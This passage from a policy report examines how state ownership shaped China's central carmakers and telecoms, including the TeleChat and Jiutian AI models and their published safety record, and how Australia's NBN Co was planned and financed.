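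Five of the six measures get worse, and they may not recover until after the manager's term has ended. The special items list covered strategic industries, so it should have offered some protection. If the carmakers were cautious because of the scorecard, their managers presumably did not trust SASAC to make enough allowance.

An unnamed insider gave the Economic Observer a similar explanation, saying that regulatory and other factors had made the companies invest cautiously and miss opportunities (quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China to Implement new evaluation criteria for auto SOEs*, 2024). Investors also seemed to think the profit reviews were doing harm. On the day of the announcement, shares in Dongfeng's listed subsidiary rose by the daily limit of 10%, while those of FAW's truck maker and Changan rose by 6.6% and 2.3% (Dou, *Chinese State Carmakers Jump After SOE Manager Seeks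 to Unshackle Their NEV*, 2024). Investors may also have been hoping for subsidies or mergers.

Profit targets were only one of the carmakers' problems. An, Qi and Yu (2024), in *State-Owned Enterprises Enter New Energy Vehicle Market with Resource Advantages*, also blame rigid personnel rules, slow decisions and dependence on joint ventures with foreign companies. FAW, for example, builds cars with Volkswagen and Toyota, and these ventures earned good money from petrol cars.

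Other companies' records also suggest that the scorecard was not the only reason the central carmakers were slow to move to electric cars. BYD, a private company, went from 416,000 passenger cars in 2020 to 3.02 million in 2023 and gave up petrol-only cars in that period. But Geely and Great Wall, also private, did not initially prioritise electric cars either. GAC, which belongs to the city of Guangzhou, moved its electric brand Aion into a separate company, brought in outside investors and gave employees shares. An and colleagues treat Aion as a success, so a state carmaker could move faster even before SASAC changed how it assessed the central ones.

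### Did the carmakers speed up?

All three companies were selling more electric cars by 2025. The table combines targets reported by Global Times with results from *Central SOEs' New Energy Transition* (2026), in which the trade publication Gasgoo reviews the two years after the announcement.

| Carmaker | Electric sales target | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| FAW | 500,000 in 2024 | 327,000 under its own brands, up more than 65%; 49% of its own-brand passenger cars |
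| Dongfeng | More than 1 million in 2025 | 77% of its own-brand passenger cars |
| Changan | 750,000 in 2024 | 930,000 passenger cars |

FAW's growth implies it sold fewer than 200,000 own-brand electric vehicles in 2024. If the target of 500,000 covered only its own brands, FAW missed it by more than half. Even in 2025, these cars made up only about a tenth of the 3.3 million vehicles the group and its joint ventures sold. For 2026, FAW wants its luxury brand Hongqi to sell 550,000 cars, up from 460,000, but that target includes petrol cars. Only 32% of Hongqi's sales in 2025 were electric.

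Much of Changan's growth in electric car sales would have happened anyway, because the whole market was switching. Electric cars rose from 31.6% of national sales in 2023 to just over 51% in 2025. If total car sales had stayed flat, a typical carmaker would have sold about 60% more electric cars. Changan's sales rose by 96% over the same period, from 474,000 to 930,000. Market growth would account for about 290,000 of the 456,000 extra cars, or nearly two-thirds. The estimate is rough, partly because the two sales figures may not cover exactly the same vehicles, but it leaves only just over a third of the increase for the new assessment and everything else Changan did.

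The timing also suggests a smaller effect. The three companies invested nearly 36 billion yuan in electric vehicles in 2023, over 60% of their total investment, while the old profit targets still applied. Changan's electric sales grew by 75% that year, faster than BYD's 62%. Changan had set up its premium electric brand, Avatr, in 2021. Carmakers usually need several years to develop a new model, so many of the cars the three companies sold in 2024 and 2025 must have come from earlier decisions.

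The differences among the three companies are also too large for one policy to explain. Dongfeng, whose sales were falling in 2023, had more reason to take risks. It moved most of its own brands to electric cars and tied project managers' income to results. FAW followed a slower plan to sell electric cars at home and fuel-efficient ones abroad, and its joint ventures still provided most of its profit. FAW may not reach Dongfeng's 2025 share of electric cars until around 2030, according to Gasgoo. The new assessment freed the electric business from profit targets, but a profitable petrol business remained just as attractive.

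Changan's position also changed in 2025, when the state moved it out of China South Industries Group, a defence company, and created China Changan Automobile Group as a separate central enterprise. Jiang (2026), in *国资委:扎实做好新央企组建和战略性重组*, reports the change as part of a wider reorganisation of state companies. The new group answers directly to SASAC, which could speed up its decisions, but the change also means that Changan's later results will not show the effect of the 2024 policy alone.

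Carmakers that no longer had to show a profit had more reason to cut prices, because a car sold at a loss adds as much to market share as one sold at a profit. China's carmakers were already in a price war in 2024, and An and colleagues reported fears that the new assessment would make it worse. In July 2025 SASAC told central enterprises to stop destructive competition and protect the value of their industries, according to KPMG's *国资国企热点政策分析* (2025). The instruction covered all central enterprises and does not prove that the carmakers had cut prices because of the scorecard. Within 16 months, SASAC had asked the carmakers to win market share and then to compete less aggressively.

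Sales figures also do not show what the growth cost. By 2025 competition had left the market with low margins, and weaker companies might not survive. Gasgoo suggests that some of FAW's sales may have come from ride-hailing fleets and government buyers, although part of its evidence is a reader's comment about Hongqi taxis in Wuhan. Such bulk orders would help a company meet a sales target but would not show that ordinary drivers wanted its cars.

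Lifting the profit targets probably sped up the carmakers a little. The best evidence is how the scorecard worked and what SASAC and the insider said about it. The sales figures are weaker evidence because they could largely reflect a growing market and earlier investment. Short-term profit targets slow down projects that lose money at first, so a treasury that demanded a profit every year might slow down an AI developer, while a more patient one that asked for market share instead could make it hurry. Many private AI investors already tolerate losses in return for growth, and a state owner using SASAC's carmaker scorecard would ask for much the same.

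The carmakers' new indicators do not clearly reward caution either. The Economic Observer's list, as reported by Global Times, includes market share, profit structure, innovation and "safety production". In Chinese regulation, "safety production" mainly means preventing accidents at work, so SASAC would not normally learn from this indicator whether a carmaker had tested its driver-assistance software for long enough.

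### Targets for 2026–2030

SASAC's five-year plan extends the push into new industries to all central enterprises. SASAC wants the share of value added from strategic emerging industries to rise by 5 percentage points by 2030, according to *China's central SOEs set priorities in push to sharpen core competitiveness* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. These industries include electric cars, new materials, aerospace and AI. In March 2026 Zhang announced that central enterprises would concentrate their assets and operations in around 20 areas within a few years, according to Trivium China's *Beijing tells SOEs to focus on core sectors* (2026).

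Central enterprises put 41.8% of their investment, or 2.5 trillion yuan, into emerging industries in 2025, up from 22% at the start of the previous five-year plan, according to China Securities Journal. The share first passed 40% in 2024, when these industries brought in almost 30% of the companies' revenue, according to a Xinhua report on the State Council's website (2025). Investment normally comes before revenue in a new industry, so the gap is not alarming in itself, but the investment figures cannot yet show whether the money was well spent.

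SASAC still asks central enterprises for profit. They earned 1.8 trillion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, and their profit margin rose to 7.5%. The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily (2026), reports that their value added per employee rose from 594,000 to 836,000 yuan a year during the 2021–2025 plan. Both sets of figures came from SASAC, and state media have little freedom to challenge them.

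Research spending shows how a target might affect the timing of work. Central enterprises spent 591 billion yuan on research in the first eight months of 2026, 2.7% more than a year earlier, and a SASAC official expected more than 1 trillion for the full year. To reach that, they would have to spend over 100 billion a month from September, up from 74 billion a month until then. Spending also rose late in 2025. The growth rate implies about 576 billion yuan by the end of August that year, and the full-year total was 1.1 trillion, so the companies recorded nearly half of it in the last four months.

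Some of this is probably ordinary accounting, since companies often settle research contracts at the end of the year. But one of the five ratios measures research spending, so a company that is behind its target in the autumn has a reason to spend quickly or to classify other costs as research.

The plan also covers AI. SASAC wants central enterprises to keep investing in computing networks, including those of the state telecoms, and to speed up the large-scale use of AI on production lines. SASAC says it will balance development and security. Xinhua's report gives figures for investment, research and emerging industries, but none for security.

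## China's state telecoms: ordered tariff cuts, 5G networks and AI models

SASAC also controls the parent companies of China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which provide nearly all of China's phone and internet service. Over the past decade, the government has told them to cut prices and build the world's largest 5G network. China Mobile and China Telecom now also develop large AI models. Unlike HUMAIN, they can fund this work with revenue from phone and internet customers, so they should face less commercial pressure than most AI developers to release a model early.

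### How companies with the same owner compete

China Telecom's shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai. Its state parent owns 63.9% of them, according to China Telecom's *中国电信股份有限公司2026年第三季度报告* (2026), and four provincial state companies own nearly 10% more. China Mobile and China Unicom also have a controlling state parent and outside shareholders.

The three companies compete for the same customers. Each has its own managers, budget and targets, so managers at China Mobile gain when a customer switches from China Telecom. The state gains nothing from the switch, and it loses money if the companies cut prices to win customers from each other. It has therefore limited the competition. In 2014 the companies pooled their towers in a joint company, China Tower, and China Telecom and China Unicom later agreed to build and share a single 5G network.

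The state also moves executives between companies. Yang Jie ran China Telecom in 2017 and later chaired China Mobile. Chen Zhongyue, who succeeded him there, had chaired China Unicom. An executive who may be running a rival in a few years has little reason to damage it.

The premier has issued instructions on prices, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the telecoms regulator, has set the timetable. If China Unicom alone stopped charging for roaming, it would lose the fees but win customers from the other two companies. If all three stopped on the same day, they would all lose the fees and none would gain an advantage. They therefore share an interest in keeping such charges, but the government can order all three to drop them at once.

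State-owned telecoms have to put the government's development goals ahead of their market interests. Investors call this "national service", according to Perez in *Why government policy has a bigger impact on China's telecoms industry*. Chris Lane, an analyst at Bernstein Research, concluded that the companies were really utilities, which would grow slowly and pay steady returns.

### "Raise speed, drop prices"

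Premier Li Keqiang started the campaign in May 2015 because he wanted faster and cheaper internet access to encourage new online businesses. He said the government could not fix internet fees, and argued that lower prices would increase data use and so raise the companies' profits. Three days later, China Unicom promised to cut mobile data fees by 20% and China Mobile by more than 35%, while China Telecom promised to cut its price per unit of bandwidth by 35%.

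A month later, none of them had fully kept these promises, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese premier Li Keqiang meets resistance*. They offered conditional discounts instead. China Mobile gave customers a free gigabyte with each one they bought, but only for use at night. China Telecom advertised 60 yuan for each gigabyte above a customer's monthly allowance, but it still charged 0.3 yuan a megabyte for the first 200 megabytes, so a customer who went over by 200 megabytes paid the advertised price of a whole gigabyte. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua attributed the delay to the companies' profit margins, which the full cuts would have reduced sharply.

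Li was more specific in his annual report to parliament on 5 March 2017. He told the companies to abolish domestic long-distance and roaming charges by the end of the year, cut the price of internet lines for small businesses, and lower international call charges. Within 24 hours, all three promised in stock exchange filings to comply. They set 1 October as the date for ending the domestic charges, but ended them on 1 September.

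In the filings, China Mobile and China Unicom also warned investors to expect an effect on revenue and net profit "to a certain extent", while China Telecom mentioned only its business operations, as Perez reported in *China’s telecom giants warn of earnings impact from tariff cuts* (2017). China Unicom later put its loss from roaming alone at about 1.6 billion yuan a quarter. At China Telecom, the charges that Li wanted to cut or abolish brought in nearly 10% of service revenue, or about 30 billion yuan a year, according to South China Morning Post's *China Telecom eyes revenue growth amid further tariff cuts*. Yang, then its chairman, said, "Raising [internet] speed costs money, while cutting prices hurts our revenue." But much of that revenue was safe, because the order only reduced some of the charges and 60% of China Telecom's subscribers already had plans without roaming fees.

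The companies probably responded faster in 2017 because the order was easier to check. In 2015 Li had asked for lower prices in general, and a company could meet that request with a night-time bonus. In 2017 customers could see from their bills whether roaming charges had ended. The deadline and the setting also made delay more embarrassing.

In 2018 the government told the companies to end extra charges for mobile data used outside a customer's home province by 1 July, and to cut mobile data prices by at least 30% that year. MIIT put the average price in 2017 at 26 yuan per gigabyte, so the target was about 18 yuan, according to Yicai Global (2018). Mobile data made up more than half of the companies' mobile revenue. After a 30% price cut, customers have to use 43% more data for data revenue to stay the same (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

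Usage grew far more than that, with mobile data traffic in China nearly tripling in 2018. China Telecom's profit rose in both 2017 and 2018 despite the warnings. Li's argument that cheaper data would pay for itself looks better in hindsight than it did to the companies' managers. Part of the growth would have happened anyway, because people were starting to watch video on their phones and prices were already falling. The cuts still cost the companies money, and SASAC expected them to raise profits regardless.

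An average price per gigabyte is also easier to lower than a customer's bill. Suppose a customer moves from a plan with 2 gigabytes for 50 yuan a month to one with 5 gigabytes for 70 yuan. The price per gigabyte falls by 44%, from 25 yuan to 14, but the monthly bill rises by 20 yuan. A company could meet much of the 30% target by selling larger plans, though only some customers would have wanted the extra data.

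The other half of the slogan, faster speeds, was harder to enforce. In 2015 most broadband customers paid for 10 megabits per second, but many received only about 4, the national average. Measuring the speed that reaches millions of homes takes much more work than checking a published tariff, which a ministry can do in minutes.

### Building 5G before the demand

China issued its first commercial 5G licences in June 2019, and the government treated the network as national infrastructure. The state telecoms companies had about 718,000 5G base stations by the end of 2020. China had 4.83 million at the end of November 2025, 579,000 more than eleven months earlier, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China’s telecom industry rapid growth in 2025 eludes Nokia and Ericsson*.

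By mid-2026 China Mobile operated 2.94 million 5G base stations, according to its *2026 Interim Results* (2026). China Telecom counted more than 1.65 million in the higher frequency bands on the network it shares with China Unicom. Sharing meant the two companies didn't have to build separate networks in the same areas, whereas three unrelated private companies might well have each built their own.

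In November 2025, 65% of mobile phone accounts were on 5G. The share was almost the same in the rich east (64.9%) and the poorer west (65.1%). A commercial company would normally build first where customers spend most, so the even spread is a policy achievement.

The financial return is less impressive. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile's customers used 16% more mobile data than a year earlier, but its revenue from communications services fell by 5.7%. A tax change explains at most about half of that fall. Revenue for the whole industry fell by 2.1%, according to *中国电信2026年半年报* (张, 2026). These figures suggest that much of the benefit went to phone users and to the companies that run video and shopping apps. They don't prove that 5G was a bad investment, because without it the operators might have lost more customers or spent more on the older network.

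Some officials had doubted the plan from the start. In 2020 Lou Jiwei, a former finance minister, said publicly that 5G was immature and that the companies had spent hundreds of billions of yuan on it without finding enough uses. The next upgrade, 5G-Advanced, faces a similar problem. China Telecom has installed one of its main features at more than 150,000 base stations, but only 4.68 million of its roughly 322 million 5G customers had signed up by mid-2026.

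The companies have since reduced their investment:

| Company | Investment in 2024 (bn yuan) | Plan for 2025 (bn yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 164.0 | 151.2 |
| China Telecom | 93.5 | 83.6 |
| China Unicom | 61.4 | 55.0 |
| Total | 318.9 | 289.8 |

The main reason is that the companies had finished most of the network. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog also cites government directives to raise market value and dividends, the same demands that SASAC added to its assessment of listed companies in 2024. The state thus asked first for fast construction, over which private shareholders had little influence, and later for cash, which benefited them.

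The 5G rollout also suggests how a state owner might handle computing power for AI. Such an owner can get a lot of equipment built quickly and evenly across the country. But it may build before anyone knows what customers will pay for, leaving the companies to find uses for the equipment.

### The Xingchen and Jiutian models

Xingchen is China Telecom's family of AI models, and TeleChat is the series of language models within it. The company's AI institute, TeleAI, develops the models and has published technical reports on three generations. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

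| Models | Date of report | Largest model | Training chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat | January 2024 | 12 billion parameters | 640 Nvidia A100s |
| TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1 | July 2025 | 115 billion | Up to about 8,000 Huawei Ascend chips |
| TeleChat3 | December 2025 | 1,119 billion | 8,192 Huawei Ascend chips |

The sizes are not directly comparable, because the largest TeleChat3 model is a "mixture of experts", which needs far less computing power than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. Each of its expert layers has 384 specialised parts but uses only eight of them, plus one shared part, for each token (the unit of text in which developers count and sell the use of a language model).

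The switch from American to Chinese chips is the clearest sign of state policy in these models. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes it as part of a move to a larger computing centre in Shanghai. American export controls had made the best Nvidia chips hard to buy, so a private developer might have made the same choice. But SASAC also wants central enterprises to rely on Chinese technology, and the switch took a lot of engineering work.

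*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a joint report with Huawei, describes how engineers checked for numerical errors. Chips from different makers round numbers slightly differently, and small errors can grow over a long training run. The engineers therefore began with a tiny model on one chip, compared the results with a reference, and added chips and parameters until a discrepancy appeared. Before one large run, they found that the training errors on two kinds of hardware diverged. They traced the problem to weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and fixed it before the run began.

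China Mobile has published less about its Jiutian models. Its chairman's statement for the first half of 2026 describes the latest version, Jiutian 4.1, as a "secure and trusted multimodal large model" (multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text). The statement does not give the model's size, training chips or test results. The company has also released small open models for mathematics and programming, with about 8 billion parameters.

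Neither family appears to be among China's leading models. The July 2025 report on TeleChat compares its best model favourably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini, but both were roughly a year old by then. The TeleChat3 report covers training infrastructure and has no section comparing the model's abilities with those of its rivals. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) cites six first places for Xingchen in competitions at international AI conferences, but such competitions usually cover one narrow task each, and the strongest developers often don't enter.

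The telecoms supply customers with other developers' AI models. In early 2025, China Mobile and China Telecom installed language models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer, at the large state oil companies PetroChina and Sinopec respectively. TokenHub, China Telecom's online platform, now offers 142 AI models, most of which must come from other developers. It handles more than 1 trillion tokens a day, according to CFi.CN's *中国电信AI算力布局加速增长* (2026), a summary of brokers' research. ByteDance, the private owner of TikTok, was already processing about 16 trillion a day with its Doubao models in May 2025.

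China Mobile's AI assistant, Lingxi, has more than 130 million monthly users. But the company can promote it to a billion phone customers, so the number reflects that reach more than the quality of the model. Both companies look mainly like sellers of computing power that also develop models, and they would be in a comfortable position even if Xingchen and Jiutian stayed a year behind the leaders.

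### What SASAC wants from the "AI+" programme

In February 2025 SASAC launched an "AI+" action plan to get central enterprises to develop and commercialize AI faster. A year later its chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, told the companies to "raise their political stance" and improve their sense of urgency, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026). SASAC wanted them to make breakthroughs in large language models, turn research samples into industrial products and invest more in computing power.

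By November 2026, SASAC had guided the telecoms to build computing clusters faster, and central enterprises had built more than 100 specialised industry models on Xingchen and Jiutian, according to Dai Xi, a SASAC planning official, in Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation*. SASAC had also published about 100 examples of AI use for other companies to copy. In one, the steelmaker Baowu controls a furnace with AI and saves tens of millions of yuan a year.

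The programme creates demand as well as supply. SASAC tells the telecoms to build computing centres, and it tells steelmakers, power companies and oil companies to use AI. Those companies can then rent the telecoms' computers. Government-related customers provide about 30% of the telecoms' cloud revenue, according to Goldman Sachs research cited by IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. China Telecom reports that its AI computers are 94% utilised. That would normally be good evidence that it had not built too many, but the evidence is weaker if some customers are using AI because their owner told them to.

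SASAC's instructions mention safety and quality. Zhang asked for reliable applications, and Dai described the telecoms' token services as secure. But reliability came up as a way to "drive large-scale implementation", and the reported results are all counts of models, data sets and uses. A manager reading these instructions would learn that SASAC wants AI in more factories soon, but not what level of testing a model has to pass first.

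### Profit and policy in China Telecom's 2026 accounts

China Telecom's net profit fell by 14.9% in the first half of 2026, to 19.6 billion yuan, and by nearly the same percentage over the first nine months. One cause was value-added tax (VAT). On 1 January the government moved mobile data, text messages and broadband access from the 6% VAT category to the 9% one. When a customer pays 106 yuan, tax included, the company now keeps 97.25 yuan instead of 100.

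The company reports that its net profit would have grown without the change, and a rough calculation makes this plausible. Mobile and fixed-line services brought in 170.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. If the higher rate applied to all of that revenue, it would cost the company about 4.7 billion yuan, more than the 3.8 billion drop in profit before income tax. However, operating profit fell by 5.6 billion, so adding back the 4.7 billion would still leave it about 3% lower than a year earlier. This suggests that the growth would have come from income outside the company's operations.

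Investments filled the gap, bringing in about 1.5 billion yuan more than in the first half of 2025. Brokers also credited the investments for a profit that beat market expectations, according to CFi.CN's *中国电信分红率提至75% 智能算力驱动增长* (2026). The tax estimate could be too high or too low, because voice calls did not change category and some business internet lines, which the company counts separately, probably did. Still, the tax does not seem to have hidden growth in the core business.

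China Telecom's board raised the payout ratio from 72% to 75% of profit. This added about 590 million yuan to the interim dividend, but the dividend per share still fell by 11.4%, as The Standard reported in *China Telecom interim profit down 15pc slashes dividend by 11pc*. China Mobile's profit fell by 6.3%, yet it raised its dividend per share by 0.3% and paid out 54.4 billion yuan, according to CLS's *A-Share Leading Companies Set to Pay Over RMB 50 Billion in Dividends* (2026). That was about 69% of its half-year profit, up from roughly 64%. China Unicom's profit fell the most, by 34.6%, according to China Unicom (2026).

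The state's taxes therefore reduced the companies' profits, even though the state wanted larger payouts as their owner. As with Brazil's export tax, the treasury gets more from a yuan of tax than from a yuan of dividends, because China Telecom's state parent receives only about 64 fen of each yuan the company pays out.

China Telecom's total investment fell by 5.3% to 32.4 billion yuan, but spending on its computing network rose by 97% and made up nearly half of the total. Investment in everything else must have fallen by more than a third. For the full year the company plans to invest 73 billion yuan, including 35%, or about 25.6 billion yuan, for computing infrastructure, according to CFi.CN's *中国电信算力投入加码 AI智惠打开成长空间* (2026). If the two computing figures cover the same kind of spending, the company used around 60% of that budget by June.

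AI computing revenue rose by 95%, but the company did not publish the amount. China Mobile's AI computing revenue grew by 130% to 5.3 billion yuan, only 1% of its total revenue. China Telecom's wider "Intelligence Business", which includes computing, data, models and applications, grew by 7.1% to 31.1 billion yuan. Revenue fell by 6.6% in the older category used in the notes to the accounts, which covers data centres, cloud services and internet lines for businesses. VAT may explain part of the difference, but the choice of category also makes the AI business look healthier.

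| China Telecom, first half of 2026 | Change | Main influence |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit | Down 14.9% | Policy (VAT) and weak phone and internet sales |
| Payout ratio | 72% to 75% | Shareholders' demand for cash, including the state's |
| Total investment | Down 5.3% | Profit, after the main 5G construction |
| Computing network investment | Up 97% | Both: SASAC's instructions and rising demand |
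| Research spending | Up 8.9% | Both: product development and SASAC's research target |
| AI computing revenue | Up 95% | Customers, some of them following SASAC's instructions |

Profit and policy are hardest to separate as motives in the computing business, because both favour expanding it. Phone service is no longer growing, so even a purely commercial board would look for something new to sell. SASAC, through its programme, is directing the company towards computing and AI. If computing had been a bad business, the figures would show more clearly how much profit the company was willing to give up for the state.

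China Telecom now calls token sales the main thread of its strategy. In the first half of 2026 it launched what it describes as the industry's first nationwide token packages, which let customers buy AI use much as they buy mobile data. China Mobile has set up a "Token Office" and is running pilot projects in several regions. Tokens are easy to count, which makes them a tempting target for managers. But blocking a risky request or holding back a new AI agent for another month of tests reduces the count, so a token target would create pressure to ship even at a company that didn't need the revenue.

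### Did the telecoms release their models more cautiously?

The telecoms' models came later than those of the leading private developers. In August 2023, regulators cleared the first group of Chinese chatbots for public use, including those of Baidu, Zhipu AI and other developers but not those of either telecom. China Telecom released the 7-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of TeleChat for anyone to download in January 2024, according to *TeleChat Technical Report* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024). DeepSeek released a 671-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in December 2024, and Moonshot AI released one with a trillion parameters in July 2025. The TeleChat3 report came five months after Moonshot's model.

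Limited and unfamiliar hardware could explain such a gap more simply than caution about safety, and the technical reports support this explanation. TeleAI started with 640 chips and then had to move its training to Chinese hardware it didn't know. The checks that Liu and colleagues describe were careful and took time, but they tested whether the chips calculated correctly, not whether the model would give someone dangerous instructions.

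Safety testing is largely missing from the published record. The first TeleChat report describes how the developers trained the model to follow human preferences, and its summary lists tests of language, mathematics, reasoning, programming and knowledge. The TeleChat3 report has chapters on numerical accuracy, training speed and the use of many chips at once, but none on safety. Developers often run tests they don't publish, and safety results wouldn't usually appear in a report on infrastructure. Still, the public has little information about the safety of a trillion-parameter model from a state-controlled company.

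Private Chinese developers don't set a high standard for comparison. DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. That was late, but it let outsiders see what the company had tested and how the model performed.

China Telecom describes a lot of security work. It has built a platform for evaluating AI security, which MIIT chose as a model case. It also reports an "accuracy" of over 97% for a system that protects users of its AI agent, but doesn't explain what the system had to detect or how many attacks it missed. Much of the rest is ordinary cybersecurity, such as stopping attempts to overload a website. This protects customers from hackers, but it would not reveal whether a new model behaves badly on its own.

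Signed safety commitments also don't distinguish the state companies from private ones. In May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish how they would test for severe risks and when they would hold a model back. Zhipu AI was the only signatory from mainland China. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign, nor did either telecom. Chinese developers have also made domestic commitments, so the Seoul list is weak evidence about whether ownership affects a developer's commitment to safety.

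State and private companies face the same regulations. Since August 2023, a developer that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot able to influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, on topics that include political content, discrimination and privacy, and for acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. These rules probably delay releases by all developers, but they give a state telecom no more reason to wait than a private company. They focus on a model's answers and deal much less with the actions an AI agent might take.

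The best test of the telecoms' caution may be how they handled another company's model. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and within about six weeks all three telecoms were installing DeepSeek models for important customers, including two of the country's largest oil companies. Private cloud companies were just as quick, but the telecoms had steady profits from phone service and could have afforded a few more months of testing. They had customers to keep, though, and a state owner about to launch a programme to speed up the use of AI.

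A similar delay to a new Xingchen model would cost China Telecom little. The whole Intelligence Business provides about 12% of its revenue, and much of that comes from renting out computers that could run other companies' models in the meantime. Commercial pressure on the release date is therefore weak, as the case for state ownership requires. The companies may have used this freedom to test more in private. Holding back a finished model on safety grounds would be a clearer sign of caution, but neither chairman mentioned such a decision in their statement for the first half of 2026, though China Telecom's did mention that the company was the first to sell token packages nationwide.

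## NBN Co: a national broadband network built to political deadlines

The Australian government created NBN Co in 2009 to build and run the National Broadband Network. The company sells wholesale access to internet providers, which resell it to homes and businesses. Unlike China's state telecoms, which built their 5G networks under one ruling party, NBN Co went through a change of government in 2013, with most of its network still unbuilt. The new ministers changed the technology. NBN Co also had to forecast a return on a network that was partly meant for places where broadband loses money. All amounts in this section are in Australian dollars.

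### Eleven weeks to design a company

The centre-left Labor Party won the 2007 election after promising to put $4.7 billion into a network that private companies would build. The government asked for bids in April 2008, but in January 2009 its expert panel concluded that none of the three remaining national proposals offered value for money. The bidders planned to run fibre to street cabinets and use existing copper wires for the last stretch to each home, a design known as fibre to the node. Telstra, the former state monopoly, owned the copper, and the state might have had to compensate it if another company took over the wires. Relations between Telstra and the government had almost broken down.

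The competition regulator, the ACCC, gave the panel another reason to avoid copper. It advised that the cabinets and their equipment would be wasted if Australia later extended fibre all the way to the home.

Ministers decided to build a full-fibre network themselves. A small cabinet committee worked out the plan, and the full cabinet saw it only on the morning of 7 April 2009, just before the announcement. The government promised fibre to 90% of premises within eight years, at a cost of up to $43 billion. Officials registered NBN Co two days later.

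In *Independent Audit NBN Public Policy Processes*, Scales (2014) called this process "rushed, chaotic and inadequate". He found no business case, no cost-benefit analysis and no serious comparison of alternatives. The communications minister had argued that such analysis was unnecessary because Australians had voted for a national network, but the network they voted for would have cost the state about a ninth as much.

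Ministers wanted work in Tasmania to start as early as July 2009. In September, NBN Co's board resolved to write to them about its concern that this and another early project were running ahead of proper planning. The company had 13 full-time employees in October, and its construction group had eight by the end of the following March. It did not receive a full set of instructions from its owner until December 2010.

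The conservative Coalition commissioned the audit after it replaced Labor in government, and Scales could not see cabinet papers. But the board had recorded its concern about planning in 2009, years before the audit, so the criticism is not based only on hindsight or party politics.

### How a forecast return kept the cost out of the deficit

Australia's main deficit figure leaves out money the government puts into a company as equity, because the government has swapped cash for shares. A $10 billion grant to build a road raises the deficit by $10 billion, but a $10 billion equity investment adds only the interest on the borrowed money, which at 4% would be $400 million a year. If the shares later turn out to be worth $3 billion, the $7 billion loss reduces the government's net worth but does not appear in the deficit. Finance officials told Scales that this treatment was essential to keep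 the cost of the network at arm's length from the budget.

According to *Alternative financing of government policies* (Wagner, 2020), the federal government can treat a payment as an investment only if it is likely to earn more than inflation and the government reasonably expects to get its money back. Otherwise the payment counts as a grant and adds to the deficit.

This gave ministers a reason to welcome optimistic forecasts. In December 2010 they publicised an expected return of 7.04% a year, against a government bond rate of 5.39%, according to PM Transcripts. SPC Network's *Efficiency, Quality and Innovation in an NBN Environment* (2011), a report for the rival network owner Optus, notes that a return above the cost of public debt was also one of the company's agreed objectives.

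NBN Co's forecast return later fell sharply, to between 2.7% and 3.5% by 2015, according to the Parliamentary Budget Office's *National Broadband Network* (2016). With inflation at 2.5%, the middle of the central bank's target range, the lower figure would leave a real return of about 0.2%. A small further fall could have made it hard to call the funding an investment.

A government that wanted to fund an AI developer in this way would also have to forecast a return from it. The company would then need revenue to justify the forecast, which would bring back some of the commercial pressure that public ownership is supposed to remove. A grant would avoid the problem, but voters would see the full cost in the deficit.

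### Coverage, a return and a date

In December 2010 the finance and communications ministers, Wong and Conroy, issued NBN Co's instructions in *Statement of Expectations*. The company had to bring fibre to 93% of premises, reach the rest by wireless or satellite, charge the same basic wholesale price everywhere and operate as a commercial entity. Politics had shaped these terms, because Labor needed the support of independent members of parliament after the 2010 election, and its agreement with two of them from rural seats promised uniform prices and an early rollout in the regions.

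City customers were to pay for this through a cross-subsidy, according to the Office of Impact Analysis (2010). Suppose 90 city homes each cost $15 a month to serve and ten remote homes each cost $100. A uniform price of $23.50 would cover the total. But a competitor could offer the city homes $18, and if it won half of them, NBN Co would have to charge everyone else about $30. Wong and Conroy therefore planned to make the network a monopoly as far as practical, and were prepared to tax rivals that targeted the areas that were cheap to serve.

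Rural coverage was in effect a public service obligation that NBN Co had to fund itself. The state has since made part of the cost visible through a levy on fixed broadband lines, which helps pay for wireless and satellite services. La Rance's *Nominal Funding Entitlement Certificate* put NBN Co's entitlement for 2025–26 at $862 million.

The promised completion date was also ambitious. In its first corporate plan, NBN Co (2010) allowed nine and a half years for construction, with a peak of 5,900 premises a day, or about 1.5 million in a year of 250 working days. Nine months earlier, the company had employed eight people in construction. NBN Co planned to charge $24 a month for the basic service.

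The table shows how the plan changed, based on Parliamentary Budget Office figures. Peak funding is the most money the company would need from its owner and lenders before its revenue could support it. The figure for April 2009 is the government's estimate of total investment.

| Date of plan or estimate | Main technology | Peak funding | Completion | Forecast annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
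| April 2009 | Full fibre | Up to $43bn | 2017 | None published |
| December 2010 | Full fibre | $40.9bn | December 2020 | 7.0% |
| August 2012 | Full fibre | $44.1bn | 2020–21 | 7.1% |
| December 2013, if full fibre continued | Full fibre | $72.6bn | June 2024 at the earliest | 7.1% only with higher prices or a subsidy |
| December 2013, new plan | Mixed | $41.0bn | 2020 | 3.1–5.3% |
| 2016 | Mixed | $49bn | 2020 | 3.2–3.7% |

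The December 2013 estimates came from a review the new government ordered. The reviewers blamed the worse outlook for full fibre on slow construction, fewer customers than planned and lower revenue per customer. To earn the promised 7.1%, NBN Co would have needed to raise prices by 50% to 80% or receive $1.9–2.5 billion a year from the state until 2040.

### A new government changes the technology

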